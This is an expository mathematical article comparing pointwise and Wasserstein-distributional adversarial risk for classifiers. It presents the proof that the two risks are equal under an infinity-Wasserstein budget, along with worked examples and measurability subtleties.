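# Distributional attacks and pointwise attacks on classifiers: when the two adversarial risks are equal

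## Two models of an attacker and the terms needed to compare them

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an object to a photograph or "spam" to an email. Classifiers that learn from data can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. To measure the damage these examples can do, one first has to specify what the attacker may change.

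Two models of an attacker are common. A pointwise adversary moves each input separately to any point within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$, the attacker's budget. A distribution-perturbing adversary replaces the probability distribution that generates the inputs with another distribution close to it. "Close" usually means that the two distributions have a small Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass has to move to turn one into the other.

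Each model defines a fixed classifier's adversarial risk as the expected loss under the worst attack the budget allows. Under mild conditions, the two risks are equal if the distributional budget caps the furthest distance any mass travels (the infinity-Wasserstein distance, $W_\infty$). If the budget caps only an average of the distances (a Wasserstein distance $W_p$ of finite order $p$), the distributional risk is at least as high as the pointwise risk, and usually higher.

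### The pointwise risk

Write $\mathcal X$ for the set of inputs, with a distance $d$ on it, and $\mathcal Y$ for a finite set of labels. Examples are pairs $(x,y)$ from a distribution $\rho$, and it helps to split $\rho$ into two factors:

$$\rho(x,y)=\rho_y(y)\,\rho_{x|y}(x).$$

Here $\rho_y(y)$ is the probability of the label $y$, and $\rho_{x|y}$ is the class-conditional distribution, the distribution of inputs with that label. In a collection of cat and dog photographs, $\rho_y$ gives the share of each animal and $\rho_{x|\text{cat}}$ describes what the cat photographs look like. The class-conditional distributions may overlap, so the same input can have different labels in different examples.

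A loss $\ell((x,y),w)\ge 0$ scores the classifier $w$ on an example. The simplest choice is the 0-1 loss, equal to 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, whose expected value is the error rate. The adversarial risk of $w$ against a pointwise adversary is

$$R_\varepsilon(w)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\rho}\Big[\sup_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell((x',y),w)\Big].$$

The supremum is inside the expectation, so the attacker, who knows the classifier, picks the replacement $x'$ after seeing the input and its label. Under the 0-1 loss, the supremum equals 1 exactly when the classifier assigns a label other than $y$ to some point within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

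Suppose the inputs lie on a line, with class 0 spread evenly between −1 and 0, class 1 spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the classifier's boundary at 0. Without an attacker, the error rate is zero. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the attacker can push every input within 0.1 of the boundary across it. These inputs make up a tenth of each class, so the adversarial risk is 0.1.

The attacker moves the input without changing its label. If the attacker shifts a class 0 input from −0.05 to 0.03, it still counts as class 0, so the classifier makes an error even though it labels every unperturbed point correctly. Some authors instead score the classifier against the correct label at the new location, which gives a perfect classifier zero risk at any budget. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) describes both conventions and adopts the fixed label, which is the convention used in the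 result that the two risks are equal.

### Moving probability mass

A distributional budget needs a distance between distributions, and the Wasserstein distances start from the notion of a coupling. A coupling of two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is a joint distribution $\pi$ of pairs $(x,x')$ in which $x$ has distribution $\mu$ and $x'$ has distribution $\nu$. One can read it as a shipping plan: $\pi(A\times B)$ is the amount of mass that leaves the region $A$ and arrives in the region $B$. Usually many plans turn $\mu$ into $\nu$, and the $p$-Wasserstein distance picks the cheapest when moving a unit of mass from $x$ to $x'$ costs $d(x,x')^p$:

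$$W_p(\mu,\nu)=\Big(\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(\mu,\nu)}\mathbb E_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[d(x,x')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},\qquad 1\le p<\infty,$$

where $\Pi(\mu,\nu)$ is the set of all couplings. The infinity-Wasserstein distance replaces the average by a maximum:

$$W_\infty(\mu,\nu)=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(\mu,\nu)}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,x')\sim\pi} d(x,x').$$

The essential supremum is the largest value, ignoring events of probability zero. So $W_\infty(\mu,\nu)\le\varepsilon$ means that some plan turns $\mu$ into $\nu$ without moving any mass further than $\varepsilon$.

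*Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives the following example. Let $\mu$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and let $\nu$ put all its mass at 0. Only one transport plan exists, because all the mass must end up at 0, and mass that starts at $x$ travels a distance $x$. The average distance is therefore $W_1=1/2$. For general $p$, integrating $x^p$ gives $W_p=(p+1)^{-1/p}$, which is about 0.58 for $p=2$, 0.79 for $p=10$ and 0.95 for $p=100$. The largest distance is $W_\infty=1$, since some mass starts arbitrarily close to 1. An attacker with a budget of 3/4 may thus replace $\mu$ by $\nu$ if the budget applies to $W_1$, but not if it applies to $W_\infty$.

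For any two distributions, $W_p$ never decreases as $p$ grows. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) derive this from Jensen's inequality in their survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They also show that $W_\infty$ is both the limit and the supremum of the $W_p$, a result they credit to Givens and Shortt (1984). The $W_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ therefore lies inside every $W_p$ ball of the same radius, so lowering $p$ can add to an attacker's options but never removes any.

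We can also compute $W_\infty$ without plans, as the smallest $\delta$ (strictly, the infimum) such that $\mu(A)\le\nu(A^\delta)$ for every measurable set $A$. Here the set expansion $A^\delta$ contains all points within $\delta$ of $A$. In the example, let $A$ be a short stretch at the right-hand end of the interval. It has positive mass under $\mu$, but its expansion has no mass under $\nu$ until the expansion reaches 0. As $A$ shrinks towards the point 1, the required $\delta$ rises to 1.

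Two further objects, transport maps and Markov kernels, describe what an attacker does to an individual input. A transport map is a deterministic rule $f$ that sends each $x$ to a single replacement $f(x)$. A Markov kernel sends each $x$ to a probability distribution over replacements, from which the attacker draws $x'$ at random. Every map is a kernel that doesn't randomise, but kernels can produce distributions that maps cannot. For example, the map $f(x)=0$ turns the uniform distribution above into the point mass at 0. No map can turn that point mass back into the uniform distribution, because a map sends 0 to a single point, but a kernel can do so by sending 0 to a uniform draw between 0 and 1.

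If one draws $x$ from $\mu$ and then draws $x'$ from the kernel at $x$, the joint distribution of $(x, x')$ is a coupling of $\mu$ with the distribution of $x'$. Conversely, on the spaces that matter here, one can split any coupling into its first marginal and a kernel. The proof that the two adversarial risks are equal relies largely on converting between kernels and couplings in both directions.

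### The distributional risk

A distribution-perturbing adversary leaves the label probabilities $\rho_y$ alone and replaces each class-conditional distribution $\rho_{x|y}$ by some $\rho'_{x|y}$ within the budget. The adversarial risk is the highest expected loss this attacker can reach:

$$\widehat R^{\,p}_\varepsilon(w)=\sup\Big\{\mathbb E_{y\sim\rho_y}\,\mathbb E_{x'\sim\rho'_{x|y}}\big[\ell((x',y),w)\big]\;:\;W_p(\rho_{x|y},\rho'_{x|y})\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every label } y\Big\}.$$

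Now the supremum is outside the expectation, and the attacker chooses whole distributions without pairing each original input with a replacement. For either type of attacker, the optimal adversarial risk is the minimum risk over all available classifiers.

Many papers instead use a single Wasserstein ball around the joint distribution of inputs and labels, with an infinite cost for changing a label. Examples include *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) and *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025). At $p=\infty$ the two formulations impose the same constraint. At finite $p$ the single ball is larger, since the attacker can move one class by more than $\varepsilon$ if it moves another by less. With two equally likely classes and $p=1$, for example, the attacker could shift every input of one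 class by $2\varepsilon$ and leave the other class unchanged.

The same freedom exists within a class, and it is what separates finite orders from $W_\infty$. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, make it explicit for linear regression with squared loss on $n$ data points. There the worst case over a $W_p$ ball, for $p\ge 2$, equals the worst case for an attacker who moves input $i$ by up to $t_i$, with the individual allowances subject to

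$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon.$$

With four inputs, $\varepsilon=1$ and $p=2$, the attacker may move all four inputs by 1, or move one by 2 and leave the other three unchanged. At $p=\infty$, each input may move by at most 1 ($t_i\le 1$), which is the pointwise attacker's constraint.

Despite their name, the "Wasserstein adversarial examples" in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) are pointwise rather than distributional. The attack moves pixel mass around within a single image, so it is a pointwise attack with an unusual choice of $d$.

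### Why anyone wants to compare them

The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training. At each step, the trainer searches for a damaging perturbation of each training input, typically by following the gradient of the loss, and then updates the classifier to do better on the perturbed inputs. This approximately minimises the pointwise risk on the training set. It works fairly well in practice, but a classifier that does well on perturbed training data may still do badly on perturbed data it has never seen.

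Distributionally robust optimisation is the study of decisions that perform best under the worst distribution in some set. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. A set defined by a few moments can contain very different distributions, and later researchers turned to balls around a reference distribution, usually the empirical distribution of the data. Wasserstein balls are useful here because the distance is still meaningful when two distributions place their probability on different points, as the empirical distribution of a finite sample and a continuous population distribution typically do.

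Distributionally robust optimization has tools that adversarial training lacked, including duality. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) shows under very general conditions that, for finite $p$, the search over all distributions in the ball reduces to a search over one number, the attacker's penalty $\lambda$ per unit of $d(x,x')^p$. The paper also treats $W_\infty$, and later authors cite it for the general form of the equality.

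Low worst-case loss around the training sample can also guarantee low adversarial risk on the population. Suppose the true distribution $D$ lies within $\varepsilon_1$ of the sample in $W_p$. By the triangle inequality, every distribution within $\varepsilon_2$ of $D$ lies within $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ of the sample. A classifier with low worst-case loss over this larger ball around the sample therefore has low distributional risk around $D$ at budget $\varepsilon_2$, and hence low pointwise risk at the same budget. The last step requires only that pointwise risk is at most distributional risk. At finite $p$, however, the guarantee on pointwise risk may be loose, because it also covers attacks that no pointwise adversary could carry out.

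### Where the comparison came from

That triangle argument comes from Staib and Jegelka's *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, a 2017 workshop paper that also uses the term "pointwise adversary". They stated that the distributional adversary is at least as strong for every $p$ from 1 to infinity, with equality at $p=\infty$. For the inequality, they used the map that sends each input to its worst replacement within $\varepsilon$. This map moves no input further than $\varepsilon$, so the distribution it produces lies in the Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ for every $p$. They justified the equality in one sentence, saying that no point can move more than $\varepsilon$ under a $W_\infty$ constraint.

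Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, used the same map and proved only the inequality. This was enough to derive upper bounds on the pointwise risk of support vector machines, deep neural networks and other models. The inequality holds for every order $p$, so they could use $p=1$.

Both arguments take for granted that a worst replacement exists for every input and that a measurable rule can select it. Pydi and Jog pointed out in 2019 that this is not true in general. The supremum inside the pointwise risk may not even be a measurable function of $x$, in which case its expectation has no meaning. They therefore redefined the pointwise adversary (in their terms a "data-perturbing" one) as a collection of Markov kernels, one for each label, that with probability one move no input further than $\varepsilon$. With $R_\varepsilon$ now standing for the highest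 expected loss over such kernels, they proved

$$R_\varepsilon(w)=\widehat R^{\,\infty}_\varepsilon(w)\le\widehat R^{\,p}_\varepsilon(w)\qquad\text{for every } p\ge 1.$$

Researchers now routinely rely on this relation. Stefansson and colleagues treat the equivalence of adversarial training and $W_\infty$ robust optimisation as known "under mild conditions". Researchers also still train classifiers specifically against distributional attacks. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image classifiers that already resisted pointwise attacks, and improved their distributional robustness without changing their pointwise robustness.

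By 2022 the literature had four versions of the risk: the supremum over a ball around each input, the best transport map, the best kernel, and the best distribution in a $W_\infty$ ball. Pydi and Jog compared them. Every map is a kernel, and every kernel that respects the budget produces distributions inside the ball, so the risk for maps is at most the risk for kernels, which is at most the risk for distributions. It is harder to go from an arbitrary distribution in the ball back to a rule that moves individual inputs.

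## Why an infinity-Wasserstein ball gives the same risk as moving each input

If the rule that moves inputs may randomise, then for any distribution in the $W_\infty$ ball there is a kernel that respects the budget and produces it. Pydi and Jog proved this as part of the first theorem of their 2019 paper, and the equality of the two risks follows from it.

To state the theorem, fix a classifier $w$ and a budget $\varepsilon$, and let $K_\varepsilon$ be the set of pointwise attacks that respect the budget. As before, such an attack $\kappa$ consists of one Markov kernel $\kappa_y$ per label. For every measurable set $A$, the probability $\kappa_y(x,A)$ that the replacement for $x$ lies in $A$ is a measurable function of $x$, so that one can average it over inputs. The theorem is

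$$\sup_{\kappa\in K_\varepsilon}\mathbb E\big[\ell((x',y),w)\big]=\widehat R^{\,\infty}_\varepsilon(w).$$

The loss must be nonnegative and measurable, but it need not be continuous. Pydi and Jog, who published the same theorem and proof in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* in 2021, state it for inputs in a separable Hilbert space, such as Euclidean space. The proof uses only the fact that the space is complete (no limit points are missing) and separable (some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point).

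For each attack of either kind, the proof constructs an attack of the other kind with the same expected loss. The two suprema are therefore equal, whether or not any attack attains them.

### From a kernel to a distribution

Start with a pointwise attack $\kappa$ in $K_\varepsilon$. The original input $x$ doesn't appear in the loss $\ell((x',y),w)$. The classifier receives $x'$, and the loss compares its output with $y$. The expected loss therefore depends only on the joint distribution of $(x',y)$, which consists of the label probabilities and, for each label, the distribution of the replacements:

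$$\rho'_{x|y}(A)=\int \kappa_y(x,A)\,d\rho_{x|y}(x).$$

A distribution-perturbing adversary who chooses these distributions gets the same expected loss as $\kappa$. These distributions also lie in the ball. Drawing $x$ from $\rho_{x|y}$ and then $x'$ from the kernel gives a coupling of $\rho_{x|y}$ and $\rho'_{x|y}$ under which no mass moves further than $\varepsilon$. Since $W_\infty$ is an infimum over all couplings, $W_\infty(\rho_{x|y},\rho'_{x|y})\le\varepsilon$. The pointwise risk is therefore at most the distributional risk.

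### From a distribution to a kernel

Now suppose a distributional attack replaces each label's class-conditional distribution $\mu$ with a distribution $\nu$, where $W_\infty(\mu,\nu)\le\varepsilon$. We want a kernel that turns $\mu$ into $\nu$ without moving any input further than $\varepsilon$.

It is enough to find a coupling of $\mu$ and $\nu$ that moves no point farther than $\varepsilon$. The definition of $W_\infty$ does not directly give one, because $W_\infty$ is an infimum over couplings. If $W_\infty(\mu,\nu)\le\varepsilon$, we know only that for every $n$ there is a coupling $\pi_n$ under which $d(x,x')<\varepsilon+1/n$ with probability one.

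The proof needs a coupling that moves no mass farther than $\varepsilon$, because the risk can jump as the budget grows. Suppose a class has all its mass at 0 and the classifier errs exactly on the inputs greater than 1. An attacker with a budget of 1 can't cause any errors, but one with a budget of 1.001 can cause an error every time. So an attack that exceeds its budget by $1/n$ may do far more damage than any permitted attack, however large $n$ is. The proof gets the required coupling by taking a limit of the $\pi_n$.

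A sequence of probability distributions may have no limit. For example, the point masses at 1, 2, 3 and so on move off to infinity and don't converge to any probability distribution. Tightness prevents mass from moving off to infinity. A sequence is tight if, for every $\delta>0$, a single compact set (in Euclidean space, a closed and bounded set) contains all but at most $\delta$ of the mass of every distribution in the sequence.

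The couplings $\pi_n$ are tight because they all have the same marginals. On a complete separable space, some compact set holds nearly all the mass of any one distribution. So one can pick a compact set $E$ that misses less than $\delta/2$ of $\mu$ and less than $\delta/2$ of $\nu$. A pair $(x,x')$ falls outside $E\times E$ only if $x$ or $x'$ falls outside $E$, and hence

$$\pi_n\big((E\times E)^c\big)\le\mu(E^c)+\nu(E^c)<\delta\qquad\text{for every }n.$$

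By Prokhorov's theorem, a tight sequence of distributions has a subsequence that converges weakly to a probability distribution, which we call $\pi^*$. Weak convergence means that the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges.

The limit $\pi^*$ is still a coupling of $\mu$ and $\nu$. Any bounded continuous function of $x$ alone has the same expectation under every $\pi_n$ as under $\mu$, so it has that expectation under $\pi^*$ too. The first marginal of $\pi^*$ is therefore $\mu$, and the same argument with $x'$ shows that the second is $\nu$.

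The limit $\pi^*$ also moves no mass further than $\varepsilon$, which Pydi and Jog state without giving the reason. For any fixed $m$, the pairs with $d(x,x')\le\varepsilon+1/m$ form a closed set, and every $\pi_n$ with $n\ge m$ puts all its mass there. The weak limit $\pi^*$ must then put all its mass on this set too, because the set is closed. This holds for every $m$, so $\pi^*$ puts all its mass on pairs with $d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$. The infimum in the definition of $W_\infty$ is therefore a minimum, so $W_\infty(\mu,\nu)\le\varepsilon$ means that some plan moves no mass further than $\varepsilon$.

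The last step turns the coupling into a kernel by disintegration, which means splitting a joint distribution into its first marginal and the conditional distribution of the second variable given the first:

$$\pi^*(A\times B)=\int_A\lambda_y(x,B)\,d\mu(x).$$

If $\mu$ is supported on finitely many points, $\lambda_y(x,\{x'\})$ is the mass that goes from $x$ to $x'$ divided by the mass at $x$. If $\mu$ is continuous, each $x$ has probability zero and this ratio is undefined, but a standard theorem guarantees that a suitable kernel exists on complete separable spaces.

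Repeating the construction for each label gives a collection $\lambda$ of kernels in $K_\varepsilon$. These kernels produce the same distribution of $(x',y)$ as the distributional attack, so they give the same expected loss. The distributional risk is therefore at most the pointwise risk, and the two are equal.

This argument does not use duality, the usual tool for Wasserstein problems. For finite $p$, classical duality theory applies because $W_p^p$ is the lowest expected cost of a transport plan. As Pydi and Jog point out, $W_\infty$ minimises an essential supremum instead, so the classical Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality does not apply.

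The two adversarial risks are equal for every classifier. Within any fixed set of classifiers, they therefore give the same ranking and the same optimal risk, and a classifier that minimises one also minimises the other.

### A three-point example

Suppose one class has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and the budget is $\varepsilon=0.5$. An adversary that perturbs distributions replaces this one with mass 1/4 at −0.5, 1/2 at 0.5 and 1/4 at 1.5. Is the attack within the $W_\infty$ budget, and if so, which kernel carries it out?

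Mass from 0 can get no further than −0.5 on one side and 0.5 on the other, and mass from 1 can reach only the points between 0.5 and 1.5. The quarter at −0.5 must therefore come from 0 and the quarter at 1.5 must come from 1. Each starting point has a quarter left over, which has to go to 0.5. This gives exactly one coupling within the budget:

| | to −0.5 | to 0.5 | to 1.5 | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
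| from 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| from 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| total | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the kernel, which moves each input left or right by 0.5 with probability 1/2 for each direction. An input at 0 goes to −0.5 or 0.5, and an input at 1 goes to 0.5 or 1.5. No transport map could produce the new distribution, because a map sends two points to at most two points and this distribution occupies three.

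Now suppose that the loss never decreases from left to right, and that it equals 0, 1 and 3 at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The expected loss of the attack is

$$\tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 3=1.25.$$

The attacker can do better by moving each input as far right as allowed, which is optimal because the loss never decreases to the right. An input at 0 moves to 0.5, and an input at 1 moves to 1.5. The map $f(x)=x+0.5$ makes both moves, and its expected loss is $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot3=2$. The resulting distribution, with half its mass at 0.5 and half at 1.5, also lies in the $W_\infty$ ball. By the theorem, no other distribution in the ball has a higher expected loss, so both adversarial risks are 2.

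### Why randomising never raises the worst case

The coin-tossing attack reaches a distribution that no map can reach, and yet a map has the highest expected loss. This holds generally. Under a kernel, the expected loss within a class is

$$\int\Big(\int\ell((x',y),w)\,\kappa_y(x,dx')\Big)d\rho_{x|y}(x).$$

The inner integral is a weighted average of the losses at points within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so it can't exceed the supremum of those losses. An attacker who splits the mass at $x$ between two replacements with different losses would do better to send all of it to the one with the higher loss. If no replacement attains the supremum, the attacker can still get as close to it as desired with a single point, and gains nothing by mixing several.

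This also follows because expected loss is linear in the attack, meaning that the loss of a mixture of attacks is the same mixture of their losses. In the example, the coin-tossing kernel is an equal mixture of four maps, since each of the two inputs goes left or right. The four maps have expected losses of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which average to 1.25, the loss of the kernel. In any mixture, at least one map has a loss at least as high as the average.

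Linearity would not be enough at finite $p$, where the inputs share a budget. In one example under $W_1$, all the mass is at 0, the loss is 1 at distance 1 or more and 0 anywhere nearer, and the budget is 1/2. A map has to move all the mass together, by at most 1/2, so it causes no loss. A kernel can send half the mass to 1 and leave the other half in place, which moves the mass an average distance of 1/2 and gives an expected loss of 1/2. Staib and Jegelka noted that the worst distribution at finite $p$ may need to split a data point in this way, whereas at $p=\infty$ there is "no reason to split mass".

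### Equal risks, different attackers

The theorem equates two numbers. The attackers behind them remain different, because a distribution-perturbing adversary never specifies which input went where.

Several kernels often produce the same distribution, although in the three-point example the budget determines the kernel. If the same class has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, raising the budget to 1 lets an attacker swap the two points. The swap moves every input by the full budget but produces the same distribution as leaving every input alone. The expected loss is also the same, because the classifier faces the same mix of inputs with the same label.

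Pydi and Jog distinguish the distribution-perturbing adversary by independence. It looks at the label and then draws $x'$ from the new class-conditional distribution, without regard to $x$. In the three-point example, such draws would pair 0 with 1.5 an eighth of the time and 1 with −0.5 another eighth, so a quarter of the pairs would be 1.5 apart, three times the budget. The attack is still allowed because $W_\infty\le\varepsilon$ only requires that some coupling keeps every pair within $\varepsilon$, and the adversary doesn't have to draw inputs from that coupling.

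None of this affects the expected loss, but it would affect a quantity that depends on the pair $(x,x')$. One example is "prediction-change" risk, which counts how often the attack changes the classifier's output. Pydi and Jog list it in their 2022 paper but set it aside. If the classifier gives different labels to 0 and 1, swapping the two inputs changes every prediction, while leaving them in place changes none. Both attacks produce the same distribution, so the distribution alone doesn't determine how many predictions changed.

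### The supremum inside the expectation

The theorem doesn't cover the original definition of the pointwise risk as an expected supremum, which most papers use. The kernel definition takes the supremum outside the expectation of the loss, so the loss only needs to be measurable. To extend the theorem to the expected supremum, one must also show that the worst-case loss is a measurable function of $x$ and that its expectation equals the supremum over kernels.

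The averaging argument settles half of the second task, since it shows that no kernel within the budget can have an expected loss above the expected supremum. The other half requires attacks whose loss comes arbitrarily close to the supremum at almost every input, and each attack must be a measurable rule. Pydi and Jog proved in 2022 that such attacks exist under mild conditions on the loss.

The earlier proofs by Staib and Jegelka and by Tu and colleagues skipped this step. Both took for granted that a measurable map sends each input $x$ to a maximiser $x^*$, a replacement with the highest loss within reach. (Tu and colleagues allow more general neighbourhoods than balls.)

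The maximiser may not exist. Suppose the loss equals $x'$ for $0\le x'<0.5$ and 0 elsewhere, and consider an input at 0 with a budget of 0.5. An attacker can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 0.5 but can't reach it, so $x^*$ is undefined and the proof fails. The two risks are still equal, since the attacker can move the input to $0.5-1/n$ for any large $n$.

Ties cause a different problem. If the loss is constant, for example, every point within reach is a maximiser, so we need a rule for choosing $x^*$. If that rule is not a measurable function, $x^*$ has no well-defined distribution. With a constant loss, we can leave every input in place, which is a measurable rule. In general, we need a measurable selection theorem, which guarantees that some measurable rule picks a point from each set of maximisers.

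The gap matters little for Tu and colleagues, because they later derive their risk bounds under the assumption that the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning that it never jumps down in the limit. In Euclidean space, such a function has a maximum on every closed ball, and Pydi and Jog's 2022 paper shows that a measurable map can select a point where it is attained. Staib and Jegelka state their proposition without any condition on the loss, so their proof needs an extra assumption of this kind. Their one-sentence argument for equality at $p=\infty$ also assumes that the infimum in $W_\infty$ is a minimum, which the limit argument with Prokhorov's theorem proves.

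Later work has relied on the early version. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) studies attackers who slightly perturb correctly labelled training data so that classifiers trained on it do badly on clean data. Suppose the perturbed distribution $\widehat D$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of the clean distribution $D$ in $W_\infty$. Distance is symmetric, so $D$ also lies in the $\varepsilon$-ball around $\widehat D$, and the ordinary risk on $D$ is at most the worst risk over that ball. The researchers then replace this worst risk with the pointwise adversarial risk on $\widehat D$, citing Staib and Jegelka's proposition and a later lemma by others. Adversarial training on the perturbed data therefore minimises an upper bound on the ordinary risk on clean data.

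The gap in the early proof doesn't affect this conclusion, which only requires that the distributional risk is at most the pointwise risk. This inequality holds because, under any coupling within the budget, the loss at $x'$ never exceeds the supremum around $x$. The argument needs the supremum to be measurable but doesn't use a maximiser.

More recent papers tend to address these points openly. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), which also works with $W_\infty$ balls, notes that one must show that the local supremum is measurable before defining the risk. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) treats an attacker who is penalised for distance instead of limited by a hard cap. It defines the worst attack as a Borel-measurable selection from the set of maximisers and proves that applying this map to the data produces a worst-case distribution.

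## What the loss and the classifier must satisfy

Extending the theorem about kernels to the usual pointwise risk, with the supremum inside the expectation, takes some conditions on the loss. Fix a classifier and a label, let $\mu$ be the class-conditional distribution, and write $\phi(x)$ for the loss at $x$. The worst-case loss around $x$ is

$$\phi_\varepsilon(x)=\sup_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\phi(x').$$

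The extension requires that $\phi_\varepsilon$ has an expectation under $\mu$, and that this expectation equals the supremum of the expected loss over the $W_\infty$ ball around $\mu$. This equality does not guarantee that any attack reaches the supremum.

For every Borel loss, the risks are well defined and equal, provided that one slightly extends what the distributions can measure. A worst attack may still fail to exist. Continuity of the loss guarantees one in Euclidean space, but the equality doesn't depend on continuity. (The Borel sets are the sets one can build from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. A loss is Borel if the set where it exceeds $t$ is Borel for every $t$, which covers any loss used in practice.)

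### A Borel set whose expansion is not Borel

Under the 0-1 loss, let $A$ be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong for the given label. The worst-case loss is 1 on the set expansion $A^\varepsilon$ and 0 elsewhere, so it is measurable exactly when $A^\varepsilon$ is. Other losses lead back to the same question, because

$$\{x:\phi_\varepsilon(x)>t\}=\{x:\phi(x)>t\}^\varepsilon .$$

The worst-case loss around $x$ exceeds $t$ exactly when some point within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ has a loss above $t$.

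Ordinary classifiers on $\mathbb R^d$ meet this requirement. If a classifier compares a continuous score with a threshold, one of its two decision regions is open and the other is closed. The expansion of an open set is open, and in $\mathbb R^d$ the expansion of a closed set is closed.

For Borel sets in general, however, Pydi and Jog give a counterexample in $\mathbb R^3$. They start from a known fact about the plane: the projection of a Borel set onto an axis need not be Borel. Let $S$ be a Borel subset of the square $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^2$ whose projection $S_1$ onto the first coordinate is not Borel. Now bend the square into a half-cylinder of radius $\varepsilon$ around the first axis by sending

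$$(x_1,x_2)\ \mapsto\ \big(x_1,\;x_2,\;\sqrt{\varepsilon^2-x_2^2}\,\big).$$

Let $A$ be the image of $S$, which is Borel because the bending is continuous and has a continuous inverse. Each point of the half-cylinder is at distance $\varepsilon$ from the axis point with the same first coordinate, and farther from every other axis point. The axis point $(t,0,0)$ therefore belongs to $A^\varepsilon$ exactly when $S$ contains a point with first coordinate $t$, that is, when $t\in S_1$. So the intersection of $A^\varepsilon$ with the axis is a copy of $S_1$, which is not Borel. If $A^\varepsilon$ were Borel, this intersection would be Borel too, so $A^\varepsilon$ is not Borel.

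This can't happen on the real line, where $A^\varepsilon$ is a union of closed intervals of length $2\varepsilon$. Any such union consists of an open set and at most countably many endpoints.

### Measuring the expansion anyway

The set $A^\varepsilon$ is the projection onto the first coordinate of the set of pairs $(x,x')$ with $d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$ and $x'\in A$. If $A$ is Borel, this set of pairs is Borel, so $A^\varepsilon$ is analytic, meaning that it is a continuous image of a Borel set.

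An analytic set $E$ need not be Borel, but for every probability distribution $\mu$ there are Borel sets $B_1\subseteq E\subseteq B_2$ with $\mu(B_1)=\mu(B_2)$, so $\mu(E)$ must equal this common value. A set is universally measurable if it can be enclosed in this way for every $\mu$. Pydi and Jog call the extension of $\mu$ to all such sets the universal completion. With this extension, the adversarial risk under the 0-1 loss is well defined for every Borel decision region on any complete separable metric space.

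The same reasoning covers other losses. A function $\phi$ is upper semi-analytic if $\{\phi>t\}$ is an analytic set for every $t$. The expansion of an analytic set is analytic, by the same projection argument, so if $\phi$ is upper semi-analytic, then $\phi_\varepsilon$ is too, and the expectation of $\phi_\varepsilon$ therefore exists. Every Borel set is analytic, so every Borel loss is upper semi-analytic.

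*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) states a broader result for $\mathbb R^d$, that $\phi_\varepsilon$ is universally measurable whenever $\phi$ is. The proof has a gap. For a set $A$ and a closed ball $B$ around zero, it equates the set of pairs $(h,a+h)$, with $h\in B$ and $a\in A$, with the product of $B$ and the expansion of $A$. If $A=\{0\}$ and $B=[-1,1]$, the set of pairs is only a diagonal of the product, which is a square. The gap does not affect the result for Borel losses, which the projection argument covers, and *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* cites the theorem only for those losses.

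### Closed expansions and sets of volume zero

Another way around the problem is to use the closed expansion of $A$, which contains every point whose distance to $A$ is at most $\varepsilon$, where the distance to a set is the infimum of the distances to its points. This expansion is always closed and hence Borel, so the risk is always well defined, but it can count attacks that exceed the budget. In the conference version of their paper, Pydi and Jog compare it with the exact expansion $A^\varepsilon$, which respects the budget at every input but raises the question of measurability.

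Suppose a classifier assigns label 1 on the open interval $(0,1)$ and label 0 elsewhere. A quarter of class 0 is at $-\varepsilon$, and the rest is far from the interval. An attacker can move an input from $-\varepsilon$ no further right than 0, which the classifier labels correctly. So the exact expansion, $(-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)$, excludes $-\varepsilon$, and the error rate on class 0 under attack is zero. But the interval contains points arbitrarily close to 0, so its distance from $-\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon$. The closed expansion, $[-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon]$, therefore includes $-\varepsilon$ and gives an error rate of 1/4.

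The attacker could cause these errors with any budget above $\varepsilon$. In general, the closed expansion is the intersection of the exact expansions for the budgets $\varepsilon+1/n$, so it gives the limit of the risk as the budget falls to $\varepsilon$ from above.

In the example, the two expansions differ only at $-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If class 0 had a density, these points would have probability zero and the definitions would agree. In $\mathbb R^d$ the expansions may differ on a larger set, such as a sphere, but Pydi and Jog show that this set always has volume zero.

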